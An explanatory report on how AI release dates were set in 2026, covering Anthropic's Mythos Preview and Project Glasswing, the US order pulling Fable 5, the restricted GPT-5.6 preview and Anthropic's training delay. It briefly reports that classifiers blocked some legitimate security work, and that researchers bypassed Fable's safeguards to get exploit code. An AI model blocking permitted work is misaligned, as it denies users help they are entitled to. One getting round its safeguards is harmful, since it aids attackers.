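Almost no law governed release dates in 2026, so companies set most of them, and the White House sometimes pressed for later ones. Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. In June, the US government forced the next version off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model.

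### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing a post by Dario Amodei, that Anthropic had its first models of this strength in February. In early April the company announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

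Anthropic said it withheld the model because of the danger of misuse. It described the model's abilities in a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, because the models examined different versions of the browser.

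Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how few of the serious flaws had been patched.

| Progress by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
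| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

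Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. Business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, largely because they were repairing their own code. Free software projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, so more time with a stronger model would have helped only if someone also supplied that labour.

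### A public version after nine weeks

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group includes power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group mostly lacked. It also says that a general release would need safeguards that Anthropic had "yet to develop". On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

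Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block work that could help an attacker. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's announcement on 2 June that the safeguards did not exist is hard to reconcile with a release seven days later. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had spent the weeks before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Either the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June, or the company settled for weaker ones than it had wanted. At launch, it said that probably no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak (trick into bypassing its safeguards).

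The public therefore got most of the model's abilities about nine weeks after the partners did, compared with the 24-week window in Landolt and colleagues' analysis. The full hacking ability stayed restricted for longer, and Anthropic still limits the latest version to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and by October Anthropic judged it nearly as good as Mythos at writing exploits. So Glasswing's first partners had a lead of about 20 weeks over anyone who could run GLM-5.3.

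### The "Mythos ban"

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

People debated this order in June as the "Mythos ban", although it also covered Fable and did not forbid Americans from using either model. The government used its existing export powers, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the first known US use of those powers for this kind of regulation. So although the executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to block a release, they could still use export powers to force a model off the market.

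The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, removing Fable denied attackers little, because they could get similar help from other models.

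The government still had reason to worry. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without these safeguards too dangerous for the public. If users could easily remove the safeguards, they would have something close to that version. On 12 June, officials may not have known whether the bypass exposed only routine abilities or much more.

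Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

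In return, Anthropic had to promise to report security risks and work with officials on how it would release current and future models, according to Cyber Security News's (2026) account of the government's letter. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. The voluntary federal review was now much harder for Anthropic to refuse.

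### Did Glasswing protect the public or Anthropic?

Glasswing also helped people who never had access to the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mosk found that participating firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, which suggests that they used their head start. Amodei says that by waiting, Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months, but he is not a neutral judge of this.

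Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is more sceptical and calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". He objects that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret protects the software's users, so his objection to the secrecy will become stronger if the details stay secret after the patches are out. The low patch count in May was also an early figure.

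Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges that publicly available models can find many of them. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Its ability to carry out attacks is therefore a better-supported reason for holding it back than its ability to find flaws.

The restriction may also have helped Anthropic attract investors by giving it a reputation for having a powerful model and handling it carefully. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* discusses the decision to withhold Mythos alongside the company's weaker safety pledge and its filing to go public, but the timing alone doesn't prove a motive.

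Glasswing left out many defenders. It had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Some hospitals and water companies joined only a week before Fable's launch. Fable was a limited substitute because its classifiers were designed to block some legitimate security work. Security teams could apply for fewer restrictions through a separate verification programme.

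The exclusion probably did the most harm to organisations with engineers ready to repair their own code. A volunteer maintainer who already had more reports than they could handle would have gained more from help with the repairs than from access to Mythos.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

Fable was still offline when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. The offices cited security concerns, and the administration was still designing its tests. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

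OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month when it opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

Accounts of the government's role differ. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). But in its public announcement, OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation.

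The restrictions ended on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) describes the launch as following federal approval. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI did not need permission. That was legally true, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to comply with the request.

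The 13-day preview gave partners only a short head start. If a partner found a serious flaw in free software on the first day and the maintainer took two weeks to repair it, the patch would arrive after the public launch. There are no public figures for what the 20 companies found or fixed. The preview may have been more useful as a test of OpenAI's safeguards, which the company continued to examine during that period.

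The delay probably also harmed OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because customers who wanted a rival's newest model could not use Fable until 1 July. Government pressure on both companies reduced the risk that one would lose customers by waiting, though OpenAI lost that protection for the last eight days of the delay.

### American tests before British ones

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners abroad, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported.

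That defender-first window includes defenders in only one country. It could be reasonable if American agencies used the time to repair software that both countries rely on, but it would also keep AISI from looking for dangers that the American testers missed.

The request may not have changed any public release date, because a company could skip the British tests. If a company waited for both governments to test its model, one after the other, and each took a month, the delay would double from one month to two. In the two-date calculation, a harmless model would then be worth 81.9 on release instead of 90.5.

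It is also unclear how much the request changed Anthropic's behaviour. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model to AISI within a month. If the first refusal came before the request, the company had another reason for it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

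### Postponing a model that does not exist yet

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) specifies that the security work is to protect the model's weights. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

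Some coverage, including Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated this as a delay of the model's release. Johnson also quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's recent, separate decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. That pause has no fixed length. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

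A company can withhold a model without slowing its research. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Delaying pretraining, by contrast, also limits what the company's own researchers can do, because they get the next model later.

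A pretraining delay helps defenders less than early access does, because they cannot use a model that has not been trained. They can still install existing patches while they wait. The delay also gives Anthropic time to secure its computers before there are new weights to steal. It will push the release back by six weeks only if the later stages take as long as planned.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before.

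The decision contrasts with Jared Kaplan's argument in February against holding back alone. Amodei now argues that one company's example can change the others. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, caution can help a company recruit staff and make its rivals more careful. Whether another leading developer delays its own training will be a good test of this, but by early December it was too soon to tell.

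Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion. Investors may have been reacting to other news, so the rise does not show what they thought of the delay.

### Different motives, the same date

Government pressure is the easiest motive to identify in these cases. Anthropic withdrew Fable the day it received the order, and OpenAI limited its preview after a request it had not wanted. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back before either of those events is much harder to explain.

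The two-date calculation shows why a release date alone cannot settle the question. A developer that expects to pay for about 27% of the harm waits four months, roughly the time from February to June. A developer that expects to pay for only 10%, but earns 1.9 a month by selling restricted access, also waits four months. If its restricted sales rose by half, the second developer would wait about 17 months, while the first developer's date would stay the same. An outsider would also need to know what restricted access was worth to the company.

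A shortage of computing power could also have caused the delay. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) for Mythos Preview, and later charged $10 for Fable 5. One would expect high prices and few users if the model was expensive to run. When Fable returned in July, many subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, which also suggests limited capacity. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* connects Fable's price to the company's high infrastructure costs.

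Concern about misuse, a wish to please important customers, reputation and scarce computing power were all reasons to start with a small group. Government pressure later became another. Internal records could help show how much each reason mattered. No developer gave an equally strong model to the public in April, so we can't tell by direct comparison how many attacks the restriction prevented.

| Possible reason for waiting | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
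|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Safeguards passed a test with a threshold fixed in advance, and release soon followed | Release went ahead while the safeguards were still failing that test |
| Limited computing power | Servers were full until new capacity arrived in June | Enough servers were idle in April and May |
| Favouring valuable customers | Anthropic refused maintainers of critical software who had little money | Admissions followed a ranking of security risk, regardless of spending |
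| Reputation with investors | Board papers set the timing to help the share sale | Anthropic chose the date before it considered the sale |
| Government pressure | A planned date changed after officials intervened | The company had already fixed the same date |

More than one explanation may be true. For instance, Anthropic might have had too little computing power in April and unfinished safeguards until June. In that case, the records would show which problem it solved last.

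The most useful measure of the public benefit would be how many of the flaws Mythos found had been patched on users' machines by late August, when GLM-5.3's weights became public. The total number of flaws found does not show how many machines were safer by then.

The expansion of Glasswing also allows a partial comparison between attacks on the first 50 organisations' software in April and May and attacks on the software of the 150 that joined in June. The first group was not a random sample, so differences might reflect the kind of software it maintained. Organisations that narrowly missed the first round would be a better comparison group, if Anthropic kept a ranked list of candidates.

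Some of this evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but outsiders could still check it. Johnson reports that METR and other evaluators now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, so they could compare the dates of safeguard tests with the company's computing records. The government holds the most important evidence about GPT-5.6: which customers it approved, when it approved them, and why it stopped asking OpenAI to wait.
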